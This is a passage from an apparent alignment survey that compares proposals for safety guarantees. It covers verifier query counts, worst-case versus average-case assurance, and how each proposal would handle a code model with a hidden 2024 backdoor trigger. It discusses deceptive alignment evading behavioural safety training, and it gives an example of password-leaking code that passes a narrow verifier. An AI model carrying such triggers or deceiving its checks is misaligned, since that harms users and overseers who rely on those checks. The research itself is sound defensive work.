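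Chen and colleagues show that one model can be enough if the computation is robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers doesn't change its result. The verifier can then check a random sample, as Filan suggested for matrix products, using on the order of 1/ε queries. They also give a method that needs only one query if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, but human judgment is unlikely to have that form.

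One of their motivating examples, a long legal contract, shows why robustness is a demanding condition. Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages and is acceptable only if all of them are. A single harmful clause then changes the verdict, so the computation isn't robust. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as taking the majority view of several people. This protects against scattered human errors but not against a single harmful clause, because with five judges per passage, changing three of the 50,000 judgments can still reverse the verdict on that passage. Here ε is below 0.006%, so the verifier would need on the order of 17,000 queries, more than it would take to check every passage once.

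### What guarantee does alignment need?

The code-writing model with the 2024 trigger is a useful test of all four proposals.

| Proposal | Safety claim it could support | Would it expose the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | A new mechanism formed at this point in training | Only if the measurements include 2024 prompts |
| Scale-aware interpretability | Detail missing from an explanation cannot change the output much | Only if the limit covers 2024 prompts |
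| Transfer between models | A safeguard tested on one model will work on a similar one | Only if researchers have already found such a trigger in a similar model |
| Self-proving models | No wrong answer passes the check, except with a small known probability | It would block the code, if the verifier can recognize the vulnerability |

Researchers who want worst-case guarantees argue that averages miss the failures that matter most. If a disastrous failure occurs on one request in 100 million, random testing will probably miss it, but a service that handles a billion requests a day will produce about ten of them daily. Deceptive alignment makes the problem worse because, as Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural safety measures such as training on human feedback and searching for harmful prompts are not robust to it.

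Others reply that worst-case claims about large networks are out of reach and that theories about particular distributions are more useful. They can point out that Gross and ARC doubt proofs will work for large models, and that Liu and colleagues successfully predicted loss from typical interference. Conditions on specific data, like the isometry of Nelson and colleagues, are also easier to estimate than conditions that must hold for all data. In Hoogland's version of this view, alignment mostly consists of choosing training data, so developers need to know what training usually produces from given data.

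Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of a system. Worst-case guarantees are achievable for a small program with an exact specification. Self-proving models are an example of how this can be enough even when nobody understands the network itself. The guarantee covers only what the specification includes, so a verifier that checks only whether code sorts a list correctly will also accept code that sorts the list and leaks the user's password. Measured averages are adequate where failures are tolerable and nobody is selecting the inputs. Neither approach yet covers harms that are rare, severe and hard to specify, which may include deceptive behaviour.
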